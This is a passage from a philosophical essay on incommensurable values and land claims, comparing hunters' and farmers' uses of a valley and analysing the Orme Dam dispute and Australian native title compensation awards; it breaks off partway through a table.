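This is partly right. Whether a spare room is better as a nursery or a study depends largely on whose house it is. But someone with the right to decide can still decide badly, as Vattel recognised in the case of trade. The farmers could accept that the valley belongs to the hunters, and that only the hunters may choose what to do with it, and still think the hunters are wasting good soil. Kolers has given the farmers a good reason to leave the valley alone, but to show that they are wrong about the soil, he would also need to show that no standard applies to both peoples.

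### Two full valleys

Magni (2017), reviewing Kolers's book in *The universalist dimension of territory*, objects that Kolers's pluralism is less plural than it seems, because it imposes one universal value that every claimant has to accept. Suppose a people believed that the world would soon end and thought it impious to plan for the distant future. They might fill their valley perfectly by their own account and still fail Kolers's test, because they did not intend to keep it full forever.

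Kolers answers part of this by letting each community define plenitude for itself. Outsiders only have to see whether the community is carrying out a sustainable plan, which they can do without sharing or even understanding its conception of land. So the test doesn't impose a particular culture's idea of use, but it does require everyone to care about permanence. Kolers justifies this requirement by the climate and the long-term health of ecosystems, which are at the centre of his theory, and he thinks everybody should accept these reasons. His theory therefore contains at least one standard that he treats as judge-independent.

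Magni also complains that the theory excludes groups that have a clear conception of land but haven't been able to put it into practice, such as environmental refugees. This may overstate the problem, because she says in her own summary of the book that plans alone may sometimes be enough, as when a group means to reclaim a vacant lot. But Kolers does hold that having once lived somewhere doesn't count by itself, which is hard on people who have lost their land. In his view, if loggers and ranchers have stripped a forest, the people they evicted can't return to the same place, because it no longer exists. They may be owed compensation, and they are entitled to some place where they can live by their ethnogeography as it is now.

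This theory would thus protect the hunters better before a conquest than long after one. Kolers says that emptying a place undermines the claim of whoever emptied it, which counts against farmers who drive the hunters out and plough up the graves. But the farmers' great-grandchildren would know the fields intimately and plan to keep them forever. If the hunters' descendants had by then forgotten how to live there, it is less clear how he could answer the great-grandchildren's claim.

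Two groups can also achieve plenitude on the same land at the same time. Suppose the farmers have grown wheat on the flat ground for two centuries, while the hunters have kept using the river and slopes and crossing the fields in winter. Each people knows the valley well and has a workable plan for keeping it as it is. Kolers concedes that this can happen and says no theory can rule out genuine disputes. He maintains that plenitude still lets us judge "whether and to what degree" each claim deserves support. Magni reports that in the book Kolers also proposes institutions to broker agreements between groups with valid claims.

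Magni objects that Kolers never explains how a court could use plenitude to decide between such claims, and she seems to be right. To favor one claim, the court would have to compare how full the valley is for the hunters with how full it is for the farmers. If each people defines fullness for itself, there is no more reason to expect a common scale for fullness than for graves and wheat. Kolers's test works better against a claimant who fails it outright. A technology company that expected to abandon its hardware after twenty years, for example, could not show that it would keep the place full in perpetuity.

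Plenitude is therefore a threshold that several uses might pass, and it doesn't rank those that do. Anyone who says the hunters' life can't be ranked below the farmers' needs the further claim that ways of life can't be ranked. The best-developed arguments for this kind of claim are about one person's choices.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

In Joseph Raz's example, a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist finds neither better, yet they don't seem exactly equal. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the general form of the argument, which applies to Raz's example as follows:

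1. As a career, the law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. The same legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original legal career and the musical career are not equally good either.

Step 4 follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, the two careers are incomparable.

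The weak point is step 1. Perhaps one career is better and the person can't tell which, as the philosopher Donald Regan has argued about such cases. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be missing, since the question is only how the drinks taste to her.

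A critic could accept this and insist that careers are different. Chang offers another version that doesn't depend on anybody's judgement of a particular pair. Suppose that one extra dollar of salary can never turn a legal career from worse than the musical career into better than it. The legal career is worse if the salary is low enough and better if it is high enough, so at some salary in between it is neither. If the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then be enough to turn it from worse into better, which contradicts the assumption. So at that salary neither career is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

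### Vague like "heap"

The argument about the dollar looks much like the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but anyone who repeats this reasoning enough times must call a single grain a heap. Most people attribute the paradox to the vagueness of "heap". Broome likewise attributes cases like Raz's to the vagueness of "better".

Broome keeps the musical career fixed and arranges possible legal careers in a line from worst to best. The musical career is better than the worst legal career and worse than the best. On Broome's account, it is neither true nor false that the legal careers in between are better than the musical one. The person choosing a career would then have no grounds for asserting step 1.

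Broome uses what he calls the collapsing principle to rule out the alternative, that in the middle it is simply false that either career is better. Under this principle, if it is false that music is better than the law, and not false that the law is better than music, then the law is better. He argues that the law then has a clear advantage, and that even the slightest advantage is enough, as when a pair of scales tips a little towards the heavier object.

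Suppose there were a middle region in which neither career was better. Since "better" is vague, this region should have blurred edges. At the upper edge there would be legal careers for which it is false that music is better, but neither true nor false that the law is better. The principle implies that the law is better for these careers, so the edge isn't blurred. Broome concludes that the region doesn't exist and that it is vague throughout the middle which career is better.

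Chang answers that scales are a poor model because weight comes in units, so any advantage, however slight, is some amount of weight. Where value has no units, one claim can be in better standing than its rival without being true. Other philosophers have produced counterexamples to the principle, though it still has defenders. A simpler argument for Broome's side, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, may be more persuasive. Nearly everyone accepts that words like "better" are somewhat vague, and if vagueness explains these cases, we need not believe in anything more mysterious.

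In reply, Chang points to how people resolve the two kinds of case. If Jack and Jill have to class a borderline bald man as bald or not bald, they may as well toss a coin, and if they class him differently, they don't really disagree. But suppose they have to say whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people very happy. Tossing a coin would be the wrong way to answer, and if their answers differ, each can argue that the other is mistaken. Someone who thinks these moral cases are vague could say that moral words have a special vagueness that leaves room for argument, but Chang thinks they would need to explain it.

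The valley seems to fall on Chang's side of this distinction. The hunters and farmers might agree to toss a coin for the flat ground if they were tired enough of fighting, but neither group would think the result showed which use was better.

### Mozart and a very bad sculptor

Chang has a simple argument against the common inference that ways of life can't be ranked because they are so different. On that view, graves and wheat have nothing in common, so there is no basis for comparing them. It may be hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and the obvious explanation is that music and visual art call for different kinds of creativity. But Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, a terrible artist Chang imagines who works in Michelangelo's field and has the same kinds of merit, but very little of them. So the difference between the two kinds of creativity can't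 be what makes Mozart and Michelangelo hard to compare.

Chang calls an outstanding instance of a value "notable" and a very poor one "nominal". A notable instance of one good can clearly be better than a nominal instance of another, even if the goods are nothing alike. It would be a mistake to plough up an ancient cemetery for one more sack of wheat a year, and wrong to let ten thousand people starve to preserve a campsite that nobody remembers using. Anyone who agrees with both judgements has compared very different kinds of goods.

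Chang uses this to argue for parity. She imagines a line of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. It is hard to believe that such a small improvement could make two comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor, and so on up to Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must be comparable in her fourth way, by being on a par. Things on a par differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either. As a rough analogy, one can ask whether two routes to London differ by more than an hour without asking which is quicker.

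Several philosophers have questioned this chain of small steps, which again resembles the argument about the heap. Chang limits it to cases where people can balance the relevant considerations against each other. Where they can't, one small improvement can make an incomparable pair comparable. Suppose that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's, and that an outcome is better only if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Outcome A gives two people 10 and 9, and outcome B gives them 9 and 10. Neither is better and they aren't equal, so on this rule they are incomparable. But if the first person's welfare in B rises from 9 to 10, B gives both people 10 and is better than A.

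This restriction matters a great deal in the valley because the hunters and the farmers disagree about whether anyone can balance duties to the dead against a harvest. They would have to settle that before they could use Chang's argument for parity. Her comparison of notable and trivial instances still works under the restriction, since it requires only particular judgements and not a chain, but it doesn't settle the hard cases in the middle.

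Even if the uses in the middle are on a par or incomparable, a planner must still choose between them carefully. Chang describes someone who swaps a cup of hot tea for a coffee that is neither better nor worse, then swaps the coffee for a cup of lukewarm tea that is neither better nor worse than the coffee. Each exchange looks reasonable, but she ends up with worse tea. A planner could likewise replace the hunters' valley with wheat, and later replace the wheat with a restored valley that had lost half its graves. The planner could justify each step by saying that neither use is better, but the hunters would be right to object to the result.

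### Selling a friend

Another of Raz's arguments comes closer to the idea that a way of life supplies its own standard. It concerns goods that people value partly by refusing to trade them. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) introduces it with an example in which a billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Raz thinks a real friend would refuse and would resent the suggestion. He takes the refusal to express a belief that friendship and money are incomparable, and he holds that only people with this belief are capable of friendship.

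Raz thinks a friend can't take cash for the friendship itself, though this doesn't mean that friends never give each other up for gain. People move across the country for a better-paid job, and their friends rarely take offence, because people have to balance friendship against work and everything else in their lives. The hunters might feel the same about the valley. Some of them could leave for years to earn wages in the city and still be insulted if a developer asked how much they wanted for the graves.

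Raz gives two reasons for denying that friends think friendship is better than money. If they thought so, they ought to be eager to buy friends, and they aren't. They would also have to think that anyone who preferred money was acting against reason. Raz believes that such a person makes no mistake, although he will never have a friend. Friendship and money can therefore be incomparable for one person and comparable for another.

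This would give the hunters a standard of their own, but a weak one. They would be right, as hunters, that no amount of money can be compared with the graves. But the developer would make no mistake in putting a price on the graves, because he has never taken part in a way of life in which that is forbidden.

Chang doubts that friends need to believe that friendship and money are incomparable. If she judges that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar, she has compared the two, and it would be absurd to conclude that she isn't Eve's friend. Believing them incomparable also can't by itself express a high regard for friendship, because incomparability is symmetrical, and if money can't measure friendship, friendship can't measure money either. Chang suspects that Raz is relying on another sense of the word, in which an incomparable piano performance is one that is far better than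 the others.

Chang therefore suggests that some goods are emphatically better than others. If her friendship with Eve is better than a million dollars, it is emphatically better, and would stay better however much money the billionaire added. The refusals Raz describes fit this view, since a friend may think it best to avoid selling the friendship, next best to have the friendship, and worst to have the money. Raz admits that such a ranking would explain what friends do, but denies that they think this way. Chang's view also allows for exceptions. She thinks a million dollars would be worth more than her stilted acquaintance with her butcher, which is a friendship of a sort.

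A little psychological evidence on this comes from experiments by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. People tended to choose things like friendship over money and goods for sale, and found the choice easiest when the alternative was money. Beattie and Barlas think that people follow a rule in these cases instead of weighing the options. The results would also make sense if people thought friendship much better, but they fit less well with the idea that people see no ranking.

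Chang's account seems better, and it would also help the hunters more. If graves and revenue were strictly incomparable, the hunters couldn't say that the graves matter more. If the graves are emphatically better, the hunters can say so and add that no higher offer will change the answer. But they also have to defend a ranking that the developer may dispute, and admit that a minor site might be worth giving up for a large enough benefit.

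Elizabeth Anderson, whom Chang also discusses, would advise them not to rank anything. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friend, Anderson says, you would ask what you owed to each of them, and it would be pointless to ask which was worth more. This is close to how the hunters talk about their dead. But duties can conflict. Chang points out that if you have promised to go to both a friend's wedding and your uncle's funeral, the promises alone don't settle what to do, because keeping one may fulfil your duty better than keeping the other. The farmers, who have children to feed, may have duties too.

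### From one life to another

The lawyer, the tea drinker and Eve's friend all belong to one way of life and are deciding within it. Chang explicitly sets aside the idea that people can't evaluate things across different ways of life or cultures, and asks only what we can compare within our own. That idea comes from work on rival scientific theories by Thomas Kuhn and others, and Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, treats it as separate from the other things philosophers mean by "incommensurability". A follower of Kuhn might say that some of what Aristotle meant can't be expressed in Newton's physics. Similarly, the farmers may lack the concepts to say what the burial ground is, and so could hardly rank it.

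So none of these results carries over automatically to the hunters and the farmers. Raz's argument depends on one person who finds neither career better, and there may be no such person in the valley. The hunters think the existing use is better and the farmers think growing wheat is, but their disagreement doesn't show that there is no ranking.

On Rabinowicz's account of value, two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. This suggests that a defender of the hunters would also have to show that both the hunters' preference and the farmers' are permissible, even for someone who fully understood both ways of life. It isn't enough that each people has its preference, since one of them could be mistaken.

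Ranking the two ways of life requires a covering value that applies to both and doesn't simply belong to one of them. Chang touches on this when she considers the samurai code of honour and the Protestant work ethic. Comparing them by how well they would reduce a trade deficit would miss the point of both. "Goodness as a moral code" might do better, and she thinks it would be hard to prove that the two codes are incomparable in that respect. But a samurai and a Protestant may find it just as hard to agree on what makes a moral code good.

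Chang thinks that in some cases there is no covering value. If literary merit and merit as clothing are all that count, it makes no sense to call *War and Peace* better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms. She concludes that anyone who seems to face this choice has misunderstood it. Someone choosing between a novel and a scarf for a friend's birthday should probably think about the friend's tastes. The hunters and the farmers might also find a better question, but they can't drop the original one, because in spring someone will either plough the flat ground or leave it alone.

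The comparison between notable and trivial goods seems the easiest result to extend, but somebody has to say which instances are trivial. A farmer may see an unmarked slope with a few bones in it, while the hunters know that the founders of their people are buried there. Kolers's point about local knowledge helps, because the hunters can explain which places matter most to them, and outsiders can check whether the hunters' accounts agree with each other and with how they treat those places. The farmers can explain what a failed harvest would do to them. If the hunters regard a slope as unimportant and the farmers would starve without it, there is a good case for ranking the wheat higher there.

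Even this case depends on the premise that what matters greatly to one people should matter somewhat to the other, and neither way of life supplies that premise by itself. A farmer could reject it without contradicting himself, but he would then have no grounds for asking the hunters to care about his harvest.

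## What courts and planners do when they put a figure on attachment to land

Government agencies and courts often have to settle disputes like the one in the valley before anyone has worked out whether ways of life can be ranked. Some put a figure on what people lose when they lose their land. Their methods are probably the best practical evidence on whether the value of graves and harvests can be measured on one scale.

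### The reservation behind the dam

In 1968 the US Congress authorised Orme Dam to store water and control floods where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, about 25 miles north-east of Phoenix, Arizona. Its reservoir would have covered much of the Fort McDowell reservation, where about 550 Yavapai lived.

Accounts differ on how much of the Yavapai reservation Orme Dam would have flooded. In *Orme Dam Threatens Yavapai*, Cultural Survival warned in 1981 that the dam would flood all of it. Other estimates put the area at about 15,000 acres, roughly half of the Yavapai's land. The lower figure is probably closer, since Cultural Survival was campaigning against the dam. But the acreage understates the loss, because the water would have covered the rich river-bottom land, along with homes, farms, four churches and the cemetery. Most of the community would have had to move.

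The government wanted to buy the land, and the Yavapai would get about 2,500 acres of irrigated land in return, one acre for every six the lake would cover. In a 1976 referendum they voted against selling by about two to one. The Carter administration cut the dam from its spending plans the next year, but Arizona's members of Congress got it reconsidered, and the government gave it up in 1981.

The sociologist Wendy Espeland wrote a book about the dispute, *The Struggle for Water*. According to Dobbin's (1999) review of the same title, Espeland found that the federal staff disagreed about what a rational decision was. One group of engineers had championed the dam for forty years and expected it to win on its technical merits. They kept explaining its benefits to the Yavapai, who weren't interested in them. Newer officials saw reaching agreement as a political task of finding terms everyone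 could accept. When told that the land was not for sale, these officials assumed the Yavapai were holding out for more money.

No refusal could have shown the officials that they were wrong to assume the land had a price, because they could always conclude that the offer had been too low. They brought that assumption to the negotiations, and the negotiations could hardly count as evidence for it. The assumption wasn't foolish, since people do sometimes say "not for sale" to raise the price.

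The vote complicates the Yavapai side too. If a third of the voters were willing to sell, refusing to trade the land can't simply be part of being Yavapai, in the way Raz thinks refusing to sell a friend is part of friendship. Dobbin adds that the Yavapai seemed to see their unbreakable tie to the land as partly their own creation. That is no more reason to discount the tie than to discount a land price, since people also created the idea that land is a commodity.

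Planners who want a single scale other than money often score each plan on several factors and give each factor a weight. In an invented example, a dam scores 90 out of 100 for flood protection and 0 for preserving the community, while an alternative scores 70 and 100. If preservation has weight w and flood protection has weight 1 − w, the dam's total is 90(1 − w) and the alternative's is 70(1 − w) + 100w. The dam has the higher total only if w is less than one sixth.

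This method can represent even a flat refusal. If w is above one half, no difference in flood protection can make up for losing the whole community. But the planner has to choose w before adding up the scores, and the two sides disagree about w, so the total is no more neutral than that choice.

The outcome doesn't show what the reservation was worth to anyone. Cultural Survival argued that cheaper methods could provide the same flood control and water storage. If that was right, the dam was a poor choice even for an official who gave the Yavapai's attachment no weight.

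### Timber Creek

An agency can drop a dam without pricing what it would have flooded. A court that has to compensate people for a loss that has already happened must name a sum. Australian law recognises native title, meaning rights to land that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples hold under their own laws and customs, and its holders can claim compensation when governments extinguish or impair those rights. Courts have now decided three such claims. (All sums below are in Australian dollars.)

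The first case concerned 127 hectares in the township of Timber Creek in the Northern Territory. In its summary, *Northern Territory of Australia v Mr A. Griffiths (Deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), the High Court of Australia attributes the loss to 53 acts of the territory's government and divides the compensation between economic and cultural loss.

For economic loss, the judges used the land's freehold value as the value of full native title, which includes the right to keep other people out. They then reduced the figure because the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples had lost only non-exclusive rights. The trial judge set it at 80 per cent of freehold value and the first appeal court at 65 per cent. The High Court held that it was no more than 50 per cent, which came to $320,250 before interest. This supposedly objective part of the award therefore changed twice on the same facts about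 the land.

The trial judge awarded $1.3 million for cultural loss, and that sum survived both appeals. The High Court asked whether it was manifestly excessive or out of line with community standards. A range of other sums would presumably have passed that test too, so surviving the appeals doesn't show that the figure was accurate. The court said that a judge first works out the people's spiritual relationship with their country and then translates the spiritual hurt into compensation, but it gave no rule for the second step.

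### Two mines

The second claim arose from the McArthur River zinc, lead and silver mine, also in the Northern Territory. The mine's owners dug an open pit and diverted part of the river, cutting through the path of a Snake Dreaming, one of the ancestral beings whose journeys give the land its meaning and its people their duties.

In *Davey on behalf of the Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra Peoples* (Banks-Smith, 2026), the claimants started from the $1.3 million awarded for 127 hectares in Timber Creek. The same rate over their 13,070 hectares would give about $133.8 million, but they asked for at least $225 million because they thought the harm was more severe than in Timber Creek. Banks-Smith accepted the rate as a rough check but warned against relying on it, because a small area can contain many sacred sites and a large one very few. The judge noted that there was "no algorithm, no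 tariff and little precedent", reviewed the evidence, rejected $225 million as excessive and settled on $60 million. Economic loss was $743,408.

Banks-Smith then cut the $60 million by 10 per cent, to $54 million, because the claimants had recently made an agreement with the mine's owner that included money for a place to keep cultural artefacts and for a group of Gudanji rangers. The deduction implies that other benefits can partly make up for some cultural loss, which is plausible when the benefit is a ranger group that looks after country. But the size of the deduction is as much a matter of judgement as the $60 million.

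The third claim was much larger. Fortescue, an iron ore company, has mined at its Solomon Hub in Western Australia since 2012 without the agreement of the corporation that holds native title for the Yindjibarndi people. Its leases and licences cover 563 square kilometres of their country, including about 135 that are closed for safety and that the Yindjibarndi can't enter without permission. In *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)*, Burley (2026) found that the mine had completely destroyed 124 heritage sites. Middleton Cheedy testified that ancestors' remains had gone through the crushers.

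The Yindjibarndi asked for $1 billion for cultural loss and more than $800 million for economic loss. They based the second figure on a royalty of about 0.5 per cent, which they argued miners in the region usually pay for traditional owners' consent. Burley held that the law didn't allow this method and that the evidence hadn't proved the amount. He based the economic loss on the freehold price of the land, which is mostly grazing land. The economic loss came to $136,757, plus $217,152 in compound interest, in the final orders of 1 July (Torre 2026, *Federal Court issues orders in landmark native title compensation case*).

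For cultural loss, Burley also tried the Timber Creek rate. It gave about $576 million for the whole area, which he rejected as excessive, and about $139 million for the closed part. He listed several considerations that raised the sum. The Yindjibarndi had exclusive rights over about 70 per cent of the closed land, which had been almost untouched before the mine, and some of the damage was permanent. Other considerations lowered it, because they still had other country and the land outside the mine had suffered much less. Burley borrowed the High Court's image of a painting with holes punched in it to explain why harm to one part damages the whole. He then set the figure at $150 million, with no calculation connecting it to these considerations.

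### Dollars per hectare

| | Area (hectares) | Economic loss per hectare | Cultural loss | Cultural loss per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Creek | 127 | $2,522 | $1.3 million | $10,236 |
| McArthur River, before the deduction | 13,070 | $57 | $60 million | $4,591 |
| Yindjibarndi, all leases and licences | 56,300 | $2.43 | $150 million | $2,664 |
| Yindjibarndi, closed area only | 13,548 | – | $150 million | $11,072 |

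The economic award per hectare falls about a thousandfold from Timber Creek to the Yindjibarndi case, mainly because remote grazing land is cheap. The cultural award per hectare falls less than fourfold, so the judges' assessments of cultural loss did not follow the price of land. Zillmann, Doyle and colleagues point out in *Federal Court delivers record cultural loss award* that cultural loss has become a larger multiple of economic loss with each case. By these figures the multiple rises from about 4 to 81 and then to nearly 1,100, mostly because the land was cheaper in the later cases.

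It is harder to identify what the cultural awards do follow. Measured over all the land under licence, the Yindjibarndi award was about a quarter of the Timber Creek rate, but three quarters of that land lies outside the mine, where the effects were lighter. Measured over only the closed land, the award was 8 per cent above the Timber Creek rate. The choice of area affects this comparison more than any difference between the two peoples' losses.

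The judges do not seem to have settled on an unstated rate of ten or eleven thousand dollars for each badly damaged hectare, since the rate in McArthur River was less than half that. The territory argued that only half of the land under the mineral leases might ever be developed, which would raise the rate to about $9,600, but Banks-Smith found that the evidence didn't support the claim.

Even a constant rate would be a poor sign that the awards measure attachment. Burley thought that the loss was greater at Solomon because the land had been so little disturbed, and the Yindjibarndi had exclusive rights to much of it, unlike the claimants at Timber Creek. If those differences added only 8 per cent per hectare, the awards would be following area, which both judges said they should not do. (The awards are also several years apart, and adjusting for inflation would shrink or reverse even that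 difference.)

The two mines make a better comparison because their areas are similar, at 131 and 135 square kilometres. The Yindjibarndi award was two and a half times the $60 million for McArthur River. Exclusive rights, the number of destroyed sites or the additional 427 square kilometres under licence could explain the difference. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

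The award comes to about $150,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 Yindjibarndi, but Burley didn't reach it by multiplying, and the number of people doesn't seem to have entered the calculation. The loss belongs to the group and its later generations. Under a standard based on total individual welfare, he would have needed a headcount and probably a forecast of births.

### Eleven days of ore

The Yindjibarndi claim gives a rough idea of the mine's revenue. In Lawyers Weekly's *Unsatisfactory in context of what has been lost*, the Yindjibarndi corporation's chief executive, Michael Woodley, puts the usual royalty at around 0.5 per cent of revenue. If that share comes to $800 million by the mine's planned closure in 2045, total revenue is about $160 billion, ignoring interest and discounting. The $150 million award is then less than 0.1 per cent of that, or about eleven days' average revenue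 over the mine's life.

The $150 million the court awarded for cultural loss may not be enough to make up for that loss in the Yindjibarndi's own eyes, because the court didn't ask what they would have accepted. Mining brought in about a thousand times as much, and even after subtracting its costs, Fortescue could surely have paid the award many times over, but this doesn't show that mining was the better use of the land. The court also didn't ask whether the mine should have gone ahead, because the government had approved it years before.

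The $1.8 billion claim doesn't measure the attachment either. Claimants have reasons to ask for a lot, just as defendants have reasons to offer little, and the larger part of the economic claim estimated what miners pay for consent. Many Indigenous groups do consent to mining for money, and Fortescue has seven other native title agreements, so attachment to country is compatible with bargaining over its use. But the money needn't equal what the groups give up, since some may have expected the mine to go ahead whatever they said.

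### Measuring a loss and compensating it

A court can award damages for a lost leg without believing that legs and dollars are amounts of the same thing. It has to do something for the injured person, and it can order the other side to pay money. The award can be too small or too large, but that means it is unfair, not that the court misread the value of a leg as a surveyor might misread the length of a field.

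The judges come fairly close to saying that they do this for cultural loss. For economic loss, they claim to find an objective value by asking what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For cultural loss, Burley quotes the High Court's statement that the figure is "the result of a social judgment" about what the Australian community would consider appropriate, fair or just. Banks-Smith accepts that "reasonable judicial minds might differ" on the same evidence. The High Court uses the word "translating", which suggests that the hurt already has a size that can be converted into dollars, but it also tests the result against community standards and has no independent measure of the hurt to compare it with.

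In the McArthur River case, the Northern Territory suggested that the court could learn how the claimants valued their loss from earlier dealings, including vehicles that some of them had received after damage to sacred sites. An economist might look for a price in the same way. Justice Banks-Smith didn't find this useful, partly because the court had to assess the loss objectively, so the money or goods that particular people had once accepted did not settle the amount.

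The courts therefore use one standard to describe the harm and another to set the sum. According to White & Case's *Australian Federal Court makes landmark decision on compensation entitlements for native title*, judges must understand the effects from the viewpoint of the native title holders' own laws, customs and beliefs. They could therefore accept that a mine had cut a Snake Dreaming, whether or not they shared that belief. But the sum is what the wider Australian community would rightly regard as appropriate. Woodley seems to have noticed this, describing the $150 million as the amount that "the broader Australian community would regard as appropriate".

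A court can reasonably base the payment on the Australian public's standard, as a judge imagines it, because the state is paying or ordering someone else to pay and needs a figure it can defend to everyone. But using a third party's standard to decide between the Yindjibarndi and Fortescue doesn't show that the two share one.

### What the awards can show

The $150 million may not be the final figure, because all three parties to the Yindjibarndi case have appealed. The Yindjibarndi voted unanimously in July to challenge the amount, according to Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026). *Australian Indigenous group appeals compensation ruling over Fortescue's mining impact* (Burton, 2026) reported in late August that they had lodged their appeal. Western Australia announced its own at about the same time. Its attorney-general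 supported compensation for the Yindjibarndi but wanted the law clarified for future negotiations. Fortescue had appealed by 21 September, according to *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling* (McNamara, 2026). The appeals are before the Full Court of the Federal Court, which last updated its public file, *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia & Ors* (2026), on 4 December 2026.

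Someone who thinks attachment can be priced will say that the judges priced it. They heard evidence on the land itself, compared one loss with another and rejected figures that were plainly wrong. Most people can see without a formula that an award of $1.3 million for Solomon would have been absurd. Few prices come from a formula, and a house has a price even though two valuers may disagree about it.

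This is right about comparisons between losses. Banks-Smith thought the Australian community would readily accept that the harm at McArthur River greatly exceeded the harm at Timber Creek, and it is hard to disagree. But that only ranks losses of attachment. To measure attachment and iron ore on the same scale, the judges would also need to know how much ore makes up for a given loss, and the three cases provide no way to work that out.

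The other reading is that the awards show only that a court must name a number. A judge can't just find that the parties' interests are incomparable, because then the people who had lost their land would get nothing. The range of proposals supports this reading. Fortescue put the cultural loss at no more than $8 million and the Yindjibarndi put it at $1 billion, at least 125 times as much, and both relied on Timber Creek. If two valuers disagreed that much about a house, they would not be using the same method, and perhaps neither would have one.

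The present evidence supports the second reading better, though three awards are too few to settle which is right. Thomsons (2026), a law firm that advises resource companies on the Yindjibarndi decision, sees considerable uncertainty about how courts will set later awards, and no sign of a fixed formula.

The pricing view would gain support if lawyers in later cases could predict awards from facts about the loss, such as how many important sites a project destroyed, how long people were shut out and whether their rights were exclusive. Those predictions would also have to stay accurate when the land was cheap, the defendant was poor or the claimants had asked for less. The view would gain further support if groups free to refuse a project regularly agreed to it for sums close to court awards. If awards for similar losses instead keep differing widely, or rise and fall with the amounts claimed,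 it will seem more likely that each judge is choosing a figure within wide limits.

Agreement between judges would not be enough to show that awards measure attachment to land, because judges read each other's decisions. Once a few awards have survived on appeal, courts may copy them, and the sums could become consistent without measuring anything. A better test would give several judges the same evidence, without telling them about earlier awards, and compare their figures. Even then, they might agree only because they came from the same community. It would be more convincing if Yindjibarndi elders, asked separately what sum would be fair, gave the same answer.

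## Whether some uses are better on every standard

If one plan is better for both ore production and a burial ground, nobody needs to know how much ore would make up for losing the burial ground. The farmers' most modest claim was that wheat is better by every reasonable standard, and that can be true even if the standards don't share a scale.

Given a list of standards, one use is robustly better than another if it is at least as good on every standard and better on at least one. The comparison only requires ranking the uses on each standard, so nobody has to weigh a gain in calories against a loss of revenue.

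A further principle is needed to infer that what is robustly better is better overall. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend one they call Strong Pareto, the economists' Pareto criterion applied to dimensions of value instead of people. It implies that if the standards in S are all the dimensions of value that matter, whatever is robustly better is also better overall. Weak Pareto is less demanding and applies only when a thing is better along every dimension. Hedden and Muñoz consider both principles the bare minimum for a systematic theory with several ways of being good.

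### Five plans and four standards

The scores below, out of 100, are invented. The calorie scores include crops that the reservoir would irrigate downstream. In this example, the company would leave the hunters' winter paths across the flat ground open, while the farmers would plough them up. The fifth plan would destroy the valley and benefit nobody.

| | Revenue | Calories | Present users' welfare | Cultural continuity |
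|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing use | 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Wheat | 30 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| Reservoir | 70 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Hardware | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Destruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Destruction does worse than the existing use and wheat on all four standards. It ties with the hardware on calories and with the reservoir on continuity, but does worse than each on the other three standards. All four uses are therefore robustly better than destruction. None of the four is robustly better than another, because each does better than each of the others on at least one standard.

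A planner who wants a complete ranking could give each standard a weight and add up the results.

| Weights in per cent (revenue, calories, welfare, continuity) | Existing use | Wheat | Reservoir | Hardware | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 52.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 10, 70, 10, 10 | 27 | 74 | 51 | 18 | 0 |
| 50, 40, 5, 5 | 18.5 | 55 | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 27 | 38 | 57 | 78 | 0 |

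Each of the four uses wins once, and destruction comes last every time.

A use may not be very good even if no single alternative beats it on every standard. Suppose the city paid less for water and the reservoir's revenue score fell to 50. Each of the other plans would still fall short of the reservoir on at least one of the four standards. But if scores scaled with area, splitting the flat ground 70:30 between wheat and hardware would score 51, 63, 47 and 33, which beats the reservoir on all four. So whether a use is beaten depends partly on which alternatives people have thought of. It also depends on which standards are in S, since the split would no longer beat the reservoir on every standard if the city added a secure water supply to S.

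### Too much of a good thing

Ruth Chang doubts even the Pareto principles. In one of her examples, doubling the most intense four seconds of a ninety-second roller coaster ride makes the whole ride less pleasant. In another, a murder-mystery epilogue gives *Pride and Prejudice* more literary merit in one respect but makes it a worse novel overall.

Hedden and Muñoz reply that such examples misidentify the dimensions. If balance matters, it is one of the ways a thing can be good, and the supposedly improved version has lost some of it. If a good latte needs a certain ratio of milk to coffee, the relevant dimension is closeness to that ratio. In the valley, more water in the river is better for the hunters only until it floods their camp, so the standard shouldn't be the amount of water.

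This reply seems right, but it makes the principles hard to refute, because a defender can answer almost any counterexample by adding a dimension. Each added dimension is also another on which a bad plan might do better than the alternatives.

The words "at least as good" can't be relaxed to "not worse", as Hedden and Muñoz show with an argument they credit to the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose that for any household, life on the river is neither better nor worse than life on a farm, and not equally good either. A good boat makes river life slightly better, but still neither better nor worse than farming. Three plans would give three households these lives:

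| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | farm | river with boat | river |
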